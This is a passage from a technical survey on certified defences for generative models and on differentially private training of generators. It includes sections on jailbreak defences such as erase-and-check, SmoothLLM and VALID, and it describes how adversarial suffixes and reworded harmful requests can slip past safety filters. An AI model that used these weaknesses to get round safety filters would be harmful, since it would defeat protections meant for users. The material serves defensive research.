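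The formula for Gaussian noise gives R. For the ball to still contain more than half of the outputs after a change of size s, it must contain more than a fraction Φ(s/σ) of them before the change. With σ = 0.5 and s = 0.25, that fraction is 69%. Ignoring sampling error, if a ball of radius 3 around the centre contains 70% of the outputs, no change of size 0.25 or less can move the smoothed output by more than 6. For s = 0.5, the ball would have to contain more than 84% of the outputs, so its radius would usually be larger.

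The autoencoder certificates of Barrett and colleagues also limit how far the output can move, but they constrain the network's layers during training, while center smoothing works with an existing model. The value of the guarantee depends on the distance measure, since a pixel distance of 6 could be a faint change across a whole picture or an obvious change to one face. The centre of a set of varied images can also be a blurred mixture that is undesirable as an output. Center smoothing is better suited to embeddings and reconstructions, because noisy copies of one input should give similar results.

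### Limiting the probability of any output

The definition of differential privacy (DP) gives another certificate that needs no labels. Lecuyer and colleagues used it in 2019 to certify classifiers, in a defence called PixelDP. The input takes the place of the dataset, and two inputs within the radius take the place of two datasets that differ in one record. Let N(x) be the input x with noise added. If the noise satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for every such pair, then by the post-processing rule so does anything a generator g makes from the noisy input. For any set S of outputs,

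$$\Pr[g(N(x'))\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[g(N(x))\in S]+\delta .$$

S could be all images that show a particular person, or all replies that contain a working recipe for a poison. If ε = 1, δ = 0 and the original input gives such an output with probability 0.001, no change within the radius can raise this probability above about 0.0027. The inequality holds for every set of outputs, so nobody has to choose S in advance. It covers changes to the input when the model runs and gives the training records no privacy.

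Laplace noise can provide δ = 0. Its probability density falls exponentially with distance from the centre, so moving the centre by r changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(r/b), where b is the scale of the noise and r is the sum of the absolute changes to the numbers in the input. Setting b = r gives ε = 1. Gaussian noise requires δ > 0, but the formula from randomized smoothing directly bounds how much an event's probability can change. If the input changes by σ, the probability of an event can rise from 0.001 to about 0.018.

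The bound is most useful for rare outputs. For an event of probability 0.4, multiplying by e gives 1.09, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound also weakens quickly with distance, since a change twice as large gives ε = 2 and lets a probability of 0.001 rise to 0.0074. To show with 99.9% confidence that an event has a probability below 0.001, a developer would need a reliable way to recognise the event and about 6,900 noisy runs in which it never occurs. The generator must also work well on noisy inputs, which is easier for images than for text.

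### Removing text that an attacker may have added

Attackers often hide a harmful request behind extra tokens. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a certificate against this called erase-and-check. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on. If the filter finds any version harmful, the system rejects the prompt. Covering suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks.

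The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. A filter that recognises the original as harmful will therefore reject the attacked prompt too, whatever the suffix contains. The certified detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on harmful requests without any attack. On AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests, this was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

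Extra checks give the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would reject 1 − 0.99²¹, or 19%, of harmless prompts. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the rate was only 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. Successive versions of a prompt differ by one token, so the filter's errors on them are unlikely to be independent. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. A false alarm can still arise when a harmless sentence begins like a harmful one. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill a" after a few deletions.

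The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. To cover one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 50-token prompt, the system needs about 1,000 checks. If the attacker can scatter five tokens through the prompt, it needs about 2.4 million. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check fewer of the shortened prompts. One checked 30% of them and detected more than 90% of the GCG attacks tested, but it does not provide the guarantee.

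Erase-and-check does not protect against a harmful request that the filter would miss even without added tokens. If an attacker has reworded the request, deleting tokens will not restore the original wording.

### Randomly changing characters and words

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that automatically generated jailbreaks often stop working after small changes to their characters. Their defence makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's responses to detect an attack. It achieved the best results of its time against four kinds of jailbreak, including GCG and PAIR, and resisted versions of GCG adapted to the defence. It slightly reduced performance on ordinary prompts.

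Any guarantee based on this finding assumes that the attack is fragile, meaning that it fails when a few characters change. Suppose a suffix has 100 characters, the defence changes each one with a probability of 10%, and the attack fails once five have changed. The attack then has a 98% chance of failing on each copy, so a majority vote almost always works. If the attack fails only after 15 changes, that chance drops to 7%. A jailbreak in ordinary English may still work with many spelling mistakes, just as people can still read it. The defence also needs a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones even when they contain random errors. The fragility that Robey and colleagues found is specific to particular attacks, so it can't support a certificate against all changes of a given size.

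A certificate that doesn't depend on the attack is possible when the model's output is a class. Suppose a safety detector receives many copies of a prompt, in which each token is masked with 90% probability, and flags 95% of the copies. If an attacker replaces one token, the mask hides the replacement in 90% of the copies, leaving them unchanged. Only the other 10% can change, so the detector still flags at least 85%. With five replaced tokens, it still flags at least 54%, but with six, the share could fall below half. The drawback is that the detector has to judge each copy from about one token in ten.

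Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, calculated such bounds for several kinds of random change, including masking and replacement with random tokens. They assume the worst detector consistent with the measured share of flagged copies. This detector starts by flagging the noisy prompts that the attack makes rarest, and continues until it reaches that share. They call this a knapsack problem because the share is a fixed capacity, filled with the prompts that suit the attacker best. For a GPT-4o detector on AdvBench, the bound covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. For a Llama-3-8B detector, it covered 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a region at the end.

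Real edits often change the length of a text, which replacing tokens does not. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore certifies text classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. The method deletes random tokens from each copy of the input. Two texts that differ by a few edits share most of their tokens, so random deletion often leaves the same fragment of both. Long texts can lose more tokens and still make sense, so the method uses a higher deletion rate for longer texts.

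In tests on reviews, spam and unreliable news, this increased the average certified radius by more than 50% over earlier methods, while clean accuracy fell by at most 2%. Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only four or five more edits, because a single substitution in a 200-token text, with a vocabulary of 50,000, already allows about ten million results.

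*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports certificates for ChatGPT-3.5 against word substitutions. The certificates cover an average of 3.51 substituted words on news topics, 1.58 on film reviews and 1.16 on mathematics problems, where the final numerical answer can serve as the class. However, they apply only to a shortened version of each text, which a language model produces by keeping the most important words. Changing one word in the original could change which words the model keeps.

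The proof also seems to have a gap. The method hides random words and replaces them with synonyms, and the proof assumes that two texts with the same visible words get the same replacements. But the synonyms depend on the hidden words, which the attacker may have changed. Wang and colleagues also group the altered texts by meaning and keep the largest group, but their proof that this enlarges the radius assumes that it makes the correct answer more common. Their measured results may still be useful, but the radii are weaker evidence than those of Chen and colleagues or Huang and colleagues.

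### Changing the text and the image together

An image and a caption can each be harmless but form a hateful message together. Separate certificates for the image and the caption don't cover an attack that changes both. Suppose a detector decides by majority vote over noisy copies of a hateful pair, and flags 90% of them. If the worst allowed change to either the image or the caption can lower this to 60%, the majority will still flag the pair after either change alone, but may not after both.

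*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds the combined effect of changes to an image and its text. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, replaces random tokens in the text, and calculates the lowest probability of an "unsafe" verdict that any allowed pair of changes could cause. The paper tests it on LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier, using 400 memes that the classifier labelled unsafe only when given the image and text together. On the 100 examples where at least one method gave a certificate, the average image radius was 3.76 when the certificate also covered one added token, compared with 3.99 when it covered only the image.

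These radii depend on a very low threshold. The system rejects an input if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are flagged as unsafe, a threshold that Delattre and colleagues took from Chen and colleagues. For an image-only certificate, the radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), where τ is the threshold. With σ = 1 and half the copies flagged, the radius is 3.9 at this threshold and zero under majority voting. The low threshold makes it hard for an attacker to get an unsafe input accepted, but it also makes false alarms more likely. One flagged copy in 10,000 of a harmless meme is more than twice the threshold. The certificate covers only unsafe inputs, so it doesn't limit how many harmless ones the system rejects.

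Even so, the protection for text is modest. At σ = 0.5, the method certified 38% of the examples with an image change of 0.5 and three added tokens, but almost none with five added tokens. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average certificate covered only 0.33 tokens, because changing one or two words often makes an unsafe message genuinely safe. A full certificate took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 graphics processor. A faster version took 44 seconds but gave smaller radii.

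### A bound over all prompts

Most of these certificates assume a limit on how far an attacker can change a prompt. VALID, the method introduced in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025), limits the output instead, so its guarantee holds for every possible prompt. It is meant for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering health questions.

VALID uses a capable language model L and a smaller guide model G that learns only from text on the permitted subject. L writes a reply y to the prompt x, and G then calculates how probable y is without seeing the prompt. If y has N tokens, the system accepts it only when

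$$L(y\,|\,x)\ \le\ 2^{kN}\,G(y),$$

where the developer chooses k. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times, after which the system declines to answer.

On each try, L produces y with probability L(y | x), and the system returns it only if that probability is at most 2^(kN) G(y). Over T tries, the probability of returning y is therefore at most

$$2^{kN}\,T\,G(y).$$

The prompt doesn't appear in this bound, so no jailbreak can change it. If a jailbreak makes L almost certain to write an off-topic reply, the system becomes more likely to reject that reply, because G still gives it a low probability.

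With k = 2, T = 3 and a reply of 20 tokens, the bound depends heavily on whether the reply is on topic. If the reply is off topic and G gives each token a probability of 0.01 on average, the system returns it with a probability of at most 3 × 10⁻²⁸. If the reply is on topic and G gives each token 0.25, the bound is 3, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. A higher k lets more good replies through but weakens the bound on bad ones.

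The bound applies to each reply separately, and a harmful answer can be worded in a huge number of ways. If there were 10²⁰ wordings, each with a bound of 3 × 10⁻²⁸, their total probability would be at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. With 10³⁰ wordings, the bounds would add up to more than 1 and so would not limit the total probability. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total over all unwanted replies, so they report the worst bound on a finite set of examples.

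One of the paper's own examples shows how easily someone could misread this. In it, a service with 10 requests per second that can tolerate one unwanted reply from a chosen set per year should aim for a bound of about 10⁻⁹. The service handles about 315 million requests per year, so that bound is low enough for a single reply. For a set of 1,000 replies, each with that bound, the guarantee would allow hundreds of unwanted replies per year.

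VALID also restricts replies by subject, not by harmfulness. A dangerous dose recommendation is on topic for a health chatbot, and the guide model may assign it a fairly high probability. A general assistant has no narrow subject for a guide model to learn. For a narrow purpose, the guide model can be small and add little computation. In an experiment on Shakespeare's plays, it had 33.7 million parameters, compared with about 2 billion for the main model. However, the system also has to score each reply with both models and may have to generate several before it accepts one.

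### Comparing the certificates

The table compares the guarantees. SmoothLLM is absent because its protection depends on the attack being fragile.

| Method | What the proof covers | Allowed changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with an oracle | The majority class of the replies | A small change to the image, with the text fixed | 100 to 10,000 replies per input |
| Center smoothing | How far the output moves | A small change to a numerical input | Many runs, and outputs that may be blurred |
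| PixelDP bound | The probability of any set of outputs | Any change within the noise's DP radius | Noisy inputs, and thousands of runs to measure rare events |
| Erase-and-check | A filter's "harmful" verdict | Added tokens, up to a fixed number | 21 checks for a 20-token suffix, far more for scattered tokens |
| Smoothed text classifiers | The predicted class | A few replaced tokens or edits | Typically thousands of runs on damaged text |
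| Hybrid smoothing | An "unsafe" verdict on text and image together | A few tokens and a small image change | 44 to 500 seconds per input in the tests |
| VALID | The probability of each single reply | Any prompt | A guide model, repeated replies and a narrow subject |

A developer can combine some of these methods, for example by using erase-and-check to screen prompts before they reach a health chatbot that uses VALID. VALID's bound on each off-topic reply still holds because the filter can only remove prompts, and it applies even if an attacker rewords a harmful request so that the filter misses it. Neither method would stop a reworded request for dangerous medical advice, which the filter may miss and the guide model may treat as on topic.

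## How does private training change when the model is generative or unsupervised?

DP-SGD, the usual method for training a neural network with differential privacy (DP), works on gradients. A record's gradient lists how the loss on that record changes with each of the model's parameters. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, describe what DP-SGD does at each step:

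1. Pick a batch at random, giving every record the same small chance of entering it.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient, which means scaling it down to length C if it is longer.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise to every number in the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). If g_i is the gradient of record i, the noisy sum is

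$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch}}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\,\|g_i\|/C)}\;+\;\mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2C^2 I),$$

where the last term is independent noise with standard deviation σC on each number.

Adding or removing a record adds or removes one clipped gradient, so the sum of the gradients before noise changes by at most the clipping threshold C. Adding noise in proportion to C makes that change hard to detect. None of this requires labels, so the loss can be a classification error, an autoencoder's reconstruction error or a diffusion model's error in predicting noise, because clipping limits the gradient in every case. However, each gradient must depend on only one record, which is not true of some unsupervised methods.

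Each training step reveals a little about the data, and a calculation called accounting gives the total privacy loss. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps with ε = 0.01 each. Simple addition gives ε = 10, but a standard theorem gives about 1.6 while adding 10⁻⁵ to δ. Choosing batches at random reduces the loss further, as long as nobody outside learns which records were in which batch. A step with ε = 1 for a record that is certain to be in the batch has ε of about 0.017 for a record with a 1% chance of being in it. Developers use software that computes tighter totals than these formulas.

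The privacy total includes only the computations the developer counts. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* warns that even computing a dataset's mean and standard deviation, which programs often do to rescale the inputs, needs its own privacy budget.

### Why the guarantee covers generated samples

The post-processing rule has a short proof. Let M be the private training and h the program that turns a trained generator into images. The images fall in a set S exactly when M produces a generator whose images under h are in S. DP limits how much one record can change the probability of any set of generators, so the images have the same ε and δ as the generator. If h makes random choices, the argument holds for each choice and therefore for their average.

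A hospital can thus draw a million synthetic scans from a privately trained generator with no further privacy loss. This no longer holds if a later step uses the real data again. For example, if staff discard synthetic scans that look unlike those of real patients, that selection needs its own privacy budget. Ponomareva and colleagues also recommend publishing the samples and locking away or deleting the generator, so that attackers cannot query it for more.

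### GANs: adding noise between the two networks

In a GAN, the discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator learns from the discriminator's gradients without receiving real images. The owner can therefore train only the discriminator with DP-SGD, and the privacy guarantee also covers the generator. *On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this indirect access as a main reason why private GANs are relatively robust to membership inference. However, clipping and noise weaken the discriminator, and GAN training works only while the two networks are about equally good. Changing how often each network updates can help the discriminator catch up.

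Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, moved the noise to a later point. By the chain rule, the generator's gradient for a random input u is a product of two factors:

$$\nabla_{\theta}L=\frac{\partial L}{\partial G(u)}\cdot\frac{\partial G(u)}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor describes how the generated image G(u) should change to look more real. It comes from the discriminator, so it depends on private data. The second describes how the generator's parameters θ affect the image, and it uses no real data. Chen and colleagues clip the first factor, add noise to it, and multiply the result by the second. For a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, this adds noise to 784 numbers instead of every parameter of a network.

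Clipping also discards less information here. With a standard GAN loss, Chen and colleagues measured gradient lengths of around 12, with a wide spread, so a low clipping limit would remove much of the information. They used a Wasserstein loss, whose penalty term keeps the lengths close to 1, and clipped at 1. At ε = 10, a classifier trained on the resulting digit images reached 80% accuracy on real ones, compared with 63% when the training images came from a GAN trained with DP-SGD.

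The discriminator trains without any privacy protection, so the owner must never release it. The privacy accounting is also less favourable than for DP-SGD, because one record can influence the whole discriminator, and through it the gradient for every generated image. In the worst case, a gradient of length 1 reverses direction, which is a change of 2. Chen and colleagues therefore count each generated image in a batch as a separate release. To reduce the privacy loss, they divide the data among several discriminators and train the generator with one chosen at random at each step.

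*What is the Cost of Differential Privacy for Deep Learning-Based Trajectory Generation?* (2025) also trains only the generator of its GAN for location traces privately, to keep the discriminator stable. A developer who does this and clips the gradient of each generated trace cannot use the usual DP-SGD accounting, because a single real trace may influence all of those gradients.

### PATE without class labels

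PATE trains "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data and releases only their noisy votes. The original method, from *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), adds Laplace noise of scale 1/γ to each class's vote count. One record can change only one vote, so the counts change by at most 2 in total, and each answer satisfies DP with ε = 2γ.

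With γ = 0.05, the noise has a scale of 20 and each answer has a privacy loss of ε = 0.1. If 250 teachers vote 240 to 10 between two classes, the noise almost never changes the winner, but if they vote 130 to 120, it changes the winner about 38% of the time. For 100 answers, the paper's formula gives a total ε of about 5.8 with δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 10 if the losses are simply added.

Voting requires a short list of options, which class labels provide. If 250 teachers each produced an image, the result would probably be 250 different images with one vote each. Averaging the images would usually produce a blur.

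PATE-GAN makes voting possible again by using "real" and "fake" as the two classes. Each teacher is a discriminator trained on its own part of the data. The teachers vote on generated images, and a student discriminator learns from the noisy results. The generator then learns from the student. The student trains only on generated images, so its privacy loss comes only from the votes. But if the generator is still poor and the teachers classify all its images as fake, the student learns little about how to improve them.

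In G-PATE, the teachers vote on how each generated image should change, and the noisy winner goes straight to the generator, without a student in between. A gradient can take any value, so G-PATE divides the values into a few bins that serve as classes. An image's gradient contains many numbers, and each needs its own vote, which adds to the privacy loss. G-PATE therefore first compresses the gradient with a random projection. Chen and colleagues criticise the hand-chosen bins and the high privacy loss that makes this compression necessary. A later method, DataLens, keeps only the largest entries of each gradient and has the teachers vote on their signs.

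### Autoencoders and diffusion models

An autoencoder receives the real data directly, so adding noise only at a point between two networks would not be enough. The owner can apply DP-SGD to the reconstruction loss, as for a classifier. Protecting only the decoder is a mistake, even if only the decoder will be released. Every training record affects the encoder's parameters, and the encoder produces the codes the decoder trains on. A record can therefore affect the decoder's gradients for all other records, even at steps where it isn't in the batch.

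The safe fix is to clip the gradients of both the encoder and the decoder and add noise to them. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* also suggests counting each decoder step as if it used the whole dataset. That would not be enough by itself, because a change in the encoder could still alter every clipped gradient in the sum. An encoder trained only on public data does not have this problem.

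A diffusion model is easier to combine with DP-SGD than a GAN because it has only one network to train and a simple squared-error loss. But its gradients vary widely, because each training step draws a random noise level t and random noise n for an image, and the gradient depends heavily on that draw. Ordinary training averages out this variation over a very large number of steps, but in private training every step uses up some of the privacy budget.

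Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Diffusion Models*, found a way to reduce this randomness at no privacy cost. They make K noisy copies of each image and average the losses before clipping:

$$\text{clip}_C\Big(\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(x_i,t_k,n_k)\Big)$$

Here ℓ is the denoising error on one noisy copy of image x_i. However large K is, the image contributes a single gradient of length at most C, so the proof for DP-SGD applies unchanged. If the program instead clipped the gradients of 32 copies separately and added them, one image could contribute 32C, and the same guarantee would need 32 times as much noise.

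The variance in the loss caused by these random choices is proportional to 1/K. On the MNIST digits with ε = 1, raising K from 1 to 32 lowered FID from 76.9 to 34.8, after which the gains levelled off. A larger K requires more computation because the network has to process every copy.

Dockhorn and colleagues also changed the network's size and the choice of noise levels for the training images. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. In their MNIST network, which has 1.75 million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 1,300σC. The 4,096 clipped gradients in an average batch add up to at most 4,096C, and much less if they point in different directions. With 100 million parameters, the noise vector would be more than seven times as long. At ε = 0.2, training more often on very noisy images, from which the network learns the coarse structure of a picture, also helped.

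Later work avoided the size limit by starting from a model trained on public images. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) fine-tuned networks of up to 80.4 million parameters and averaged over up to 128 versions of each image, which differed in random cropping and flipping as well as in noise. According to *Implementing Adaptations for Vision AutoRegressive Model* (2025), other researchers ran the diffusion process on an autoencoder's compressed codes, which allows a smaller network. In all these cases, the privacy guarantee covers the private images used for fine-tuning but not the public ones.

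A stated ε is only as reliable as its proof. Dockhorn and colleagues left two earlier private generators out of their comparison for this reason. One relied on the Wishart mechanism, a way of adding noise that researchers had retracted because it leaked private information. The other was an earlier attempt at a model similar to theirs, and they proved that its mechanism leaked too. Their own privacy figures leave out the privacy loss from trying several training settings on the private data. They describe this loss as small, and most work in the field also omits it.

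### Language models

For a language model, a record is usually a sequence, a stretch of text of limited length. The model predicts each token in the sequence from the ones before it, and the sequence's loss combines these predictions. DP-SGD computes one gradient for the whole sequence and clips it. Tokens in the same sequence can influence each other freely because they count as one record in the privacy proof. Google trained the language model VaultGemma from scratch with sequences as the privacy unit.

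If the training program cuts a long document into ten sequences, they count as ten records. A guarantee of ε = 1 for each sequence is then only ε = 10 for the document, with a larger δ, and it is weaker still for a person who wrote many documents. To protect whole documents or people, the program has to group the text by document or person before it clips the gradients.

Ponomareva and colleagues find that fine-tuning a language model with DP gives the best synthetic text when there is enough computing power and private data, meaning at least tens of thousands of privacy units. Another approach requires no private training and instead adds noise when the model generates text from private documents. Each new text draws on those documents again, so a fixed privacy budget limits how much text the developer can generate.

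### Losses that compare records

DP-SGD's privacy proof requires that each record affect only its own term in the loss. Contrastive learning violates this condition because its loss compares each record with the rest of the batch, so every record appears in the losses of all the others. Kong, Muñoz Medina and Ribero (2023) point out in *Differentially Private Optimization for Non-Decomposable Objective Functions* that one record's possible influence then grows with batch size.

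Adding one record to a batch of B can reverse the direction of every existing gradient. Each gradient has norm at most C, so each reversal changes the sum by up to 2C, and the new record adds its own gradient of up to C. The sum can therefore change by as much as (2B + 1)C, compared with C for an ordinary loss. For a batch of 1,000 records, the noise would have to be about 2,000 times as large.

DP-CLIP clips the gradient of the whole batch once, which limits the change to 2C. But this also limits the useful signal to length C, so a larger batch cannot increase the signal relative to the noise. Logit-DP, Kong and colleagues' method, clips the gradient of each pairwise similarity before combining the gradients. This lets more signal build up, but each record still enters comparisons throughout the batch, so Logit-DP needs more noise than DP-CLIP.

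In *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of comparisons instead. They assign each record to a random group, compare it only with others in that group, and clip each group's gradient separately. A new record changes only one group's gradient, by at most 2C. The table shows the limits for 1,000 records in 125 groups, with C = 1.

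| Gradients clipped | Records compared | Largest total signal | Largest change from one new record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per record | Whole batch | 1,000 | 2,001 |
| One for the batch (DP-CLIP) | Whole batch | 1 | 2 |
| One per group | Whole batch | 125 | 250 |
| One per group (Li and colleagues) | Within the group | 125 | 2 |

The third row shows why clipping by group helps only if the comparisons also stay within the group. The signal reaches its maximum only if all the groups' gradients point the same way, so the real advantage over DP-CLIP is smaller than 125 to 1.

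Small groups leave each record with few others to compare against. Li and colleagues partly compensate by adding altered copies of the images to the same group, which does not weaken the privacy guarantee because the copies never leave that group. Groups of about 4 to 16 worked best. Across eight datasets and two values of ε, their method beat DP-CLIP by an average of 5.6 percentage points in classifying images and 20.0 points in matching images with text. A record here is one matching pair, such as an image and its caption, so a person with 50 photographs in the data has 50 records.

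Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, causes the same problem inside the network. It subtracts the batch mean from each activation and divides by the batch standard deviation. If three records have activations of 1, 2 and 3, the first becomes −1.22. If the third record's activation is 30 instead, the first becomes −0.74. Each record's gradient therefore depends on the other records, so clipping it no longer limits any one record's influence on the update. The network also stores running averages of the batch statistics, and anyone who receives the model gets these averages with no noise added.

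Developers can solve this by rescaling each record using only its own activations, as group normalisation and layer normalisation do. They can also set the mean and standard deviation in advance from public data. Most language models already use layer normalisation or something similar, so the problem mainly affects image models.

### Clustering and PCA

K-means needs no gradients. It repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest centre and then moves each centre to the mean of its points. A private version adds noise to the sum and the number of points in each cluster, then divides the noisy sum by the noisy count to get the new centre. If every point has length at most 1, adding or removing a point changes one cluster's sum by at most 1 and its count by 1.

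Private k-means can preserve large clusters but lose small ones, because it adds the same amount of noise to each cluster's sum. If the noise on each coordinate of the sum has a standard deviation of 5, each coordinate of the centre moves by about 5/500 = 0.01 for a cluster of 500 points and about 5/20 = 0.25 for a cluster of 20. The total error also grows with the number of coordinates. With 100 coordinates, the large cluster's centre moves a distance of about 0.1, while the small cluster's centre moves about 2.5, which would put it far outside the data.

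By the standard formula for Gaussian noise, one round of these sums satisfies DP with ε just under 1 when δ = 10⁻⁵. Each point belongs to one cluster, so this ε covers all the clusters together. With tight accounting, ten rounds give a total ε of about 2.6, before adding the privacy loss from the noisy counts. Ordinary k-means often uses real data points as its first centres, but the private version must not. The guarantee covers only the centres, so publishing a list of who belongs to which cluster would still reveal something about each person directly.

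Private principal component analysis (PCA) adds Gaussian noise to the matrix that determines the components. This matrix sums the products of each point's coordinates with one another. If all points have length at most 1, one point changes the matrix by at most 1 in Euclidean distance. Computing the components from the noisy matrix is post-processing, so it needs no further noise. With 100 coordinates and noise of standard deviation 5, the noise alone can add about 100 to the apparent variation in some direction, measured as a sum of squares. A component that stands out by several hundred will survive, but the order of two nearly equal ones may be random. If the analysis first subtracts the mean of the data, that mean must be private too.

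A generator can also be trained from an average that has noise added only once. DP-MERF converts each real image into a feature vector with bounded norm, averages the vectors and adds noise to the result. It then trains the generator to produce images whose average features match this noisy average. Training can run for any number of steps without further privacy loss, since it never uses the real images again. These methods learn quickly even with a small privacy budget, but fixed features can miss much of what makes an image look right. Dockhorn and colleagues tested a related method, PEARL, on MNIST and got an FID of 121 at ε = 1, while their diffusion model reached 23.4.

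### Synthetic data from an existing generator

Private Evolution uses an existing generator, such as a commercial image or language model, instead of training one. It uses the private data only to choose among the generator's outputs. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) introduced the method for images. A large generator can probably produce something close to the private data but would rarely do so by chance, so the method steers the outputs toward that data in rounds.

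*Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) gives a version for tables. The program first asks a language model for random rows with the right column names and data types. Each private record then adds one vote to the most similar candidate row. The program adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the candidates with the highest noisy counts, and asks the language model for more rows like them, which become the candidates for the next round.

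The private records affect only the vote counts. Adding or removing a record changes one count by 1, so adding Gaussian noise to the counts gives each round a DP guarantee, and privacy accounting combines the losses across rounds. The company that runs the generator receives only synthetic candidates, whereas ordinary fine-tuning through its service would require uploading the private records.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, a candidate with 300 votes will survive, but one with four votes is hard to tell from one with none. Among 10,000 candidates with no votes, the highest noisy count would probably be about 19. A rare kind of record can therefore vanish, just as a small cluster does in private k-means.

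The winning candidates also act as cluster centres, as in k-means. Private k-means computes its centres from the private data and adds noise to every coordinate. In Private Evolution, the generator proposes the centres, and the method adds noise only to a single count for each, however many pixels or words the candidate contains. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) analyses the method in these terms. Earlier proofs that the synthetic data come close to the private distribution assumed that the generator makes variations by adding Gaussian noise without regard to the data, which is not how a language model rewrites a sentence.

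Microsoft and Apple have both adopted Private Evolution, according to *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025), and *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (2026) extends the method to tabular data. The method's main weakness is its dependence on the generator. When the private data differ greatly from what the generator learned, it performs far worse than private training, because votes can only select among candidates the generator can make. For such cases, *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* replaces the generator with a simulator, which can also be cheaper than paying for repeated calls to a large model. The voting and its privacy proof stay the same.

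## What does a privacy guarantee on a generative model protect?

Differential privacy (DP) limits the success of every attack that depends on a single training record, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. In membership inference, the attacker's true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that he answers "member" when the record was in the training data, and his false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that he gives the same answer when it was not. These are the two probabilities that the definition of DP compares, so

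$$\text{TPR}\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta .$$

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) uses this inequality to relate the measured success of attacks to ε. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 7.4% of members.

The attacker's accusations may still be reliable, depending on how many of the candidates are members. Up to 88% of the people he names could be in the data if half of the candidates are members, but at most about 7% if only one candidate in 100 is.

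For an attacker who accepts many false positives, the inequality gives a limit above 100%. Applying the same definition to the answer "not a member" gives a second limit, and the two together bound the gap between the true- and false-positive rates:

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\ \le\ \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), some private computations reach this limit, so no better general formula exists. The limit holds even if the attacker chooses the records.

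The same reasoning applies to extraction. Suppose a model trained without a certain record would emit that record's secret with probability one in a billion. If the record is included in training, the probability is at most e^ε times as high. The table gives these limits for δ = 0.

| ε | Most members found at 1% false positives | Largest gap between TPR and FPR | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion secret |
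|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 5 points | 1.1 in a billion |
| 1 | 2.7% | 46 points | 2.7 in a billion |
| 2 | 7.4% | 76 points | 7.4 in a billion |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.9 points | 3 in a million |
| 20 | over 99.99% | almost 100 points | 49% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee no longer usefully limits membership inference, but it still keeps a long random secret very unlikely to appear. The secret's initial probability is so low that even a 3,000-fold increase leaves it low. A developer worried about leaked passwords can therefore accept a larger ε than one who must hide that a patient took part in a study.

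The limit on secrets depends on δ, the prompt and the number of outputs. Setting δ to 10⁻⁵, a common choice for small datasets, raises the limit from 7.4 in a billion to about one in 100,000, because the definition adds δ to the probability. An attacker who already knows all but the last digit of a phone number can guess that digit one time in ten, and with ε = 2 the limit on their success rate is 74%. Generating more text also gives a secret more chances to appear. In a million outputs, a model that never trained on a one-in-a-billion secret would produce it with a probability of about one in 1,000, so the limit for a model that did train on it is 7.4 in 1,000.

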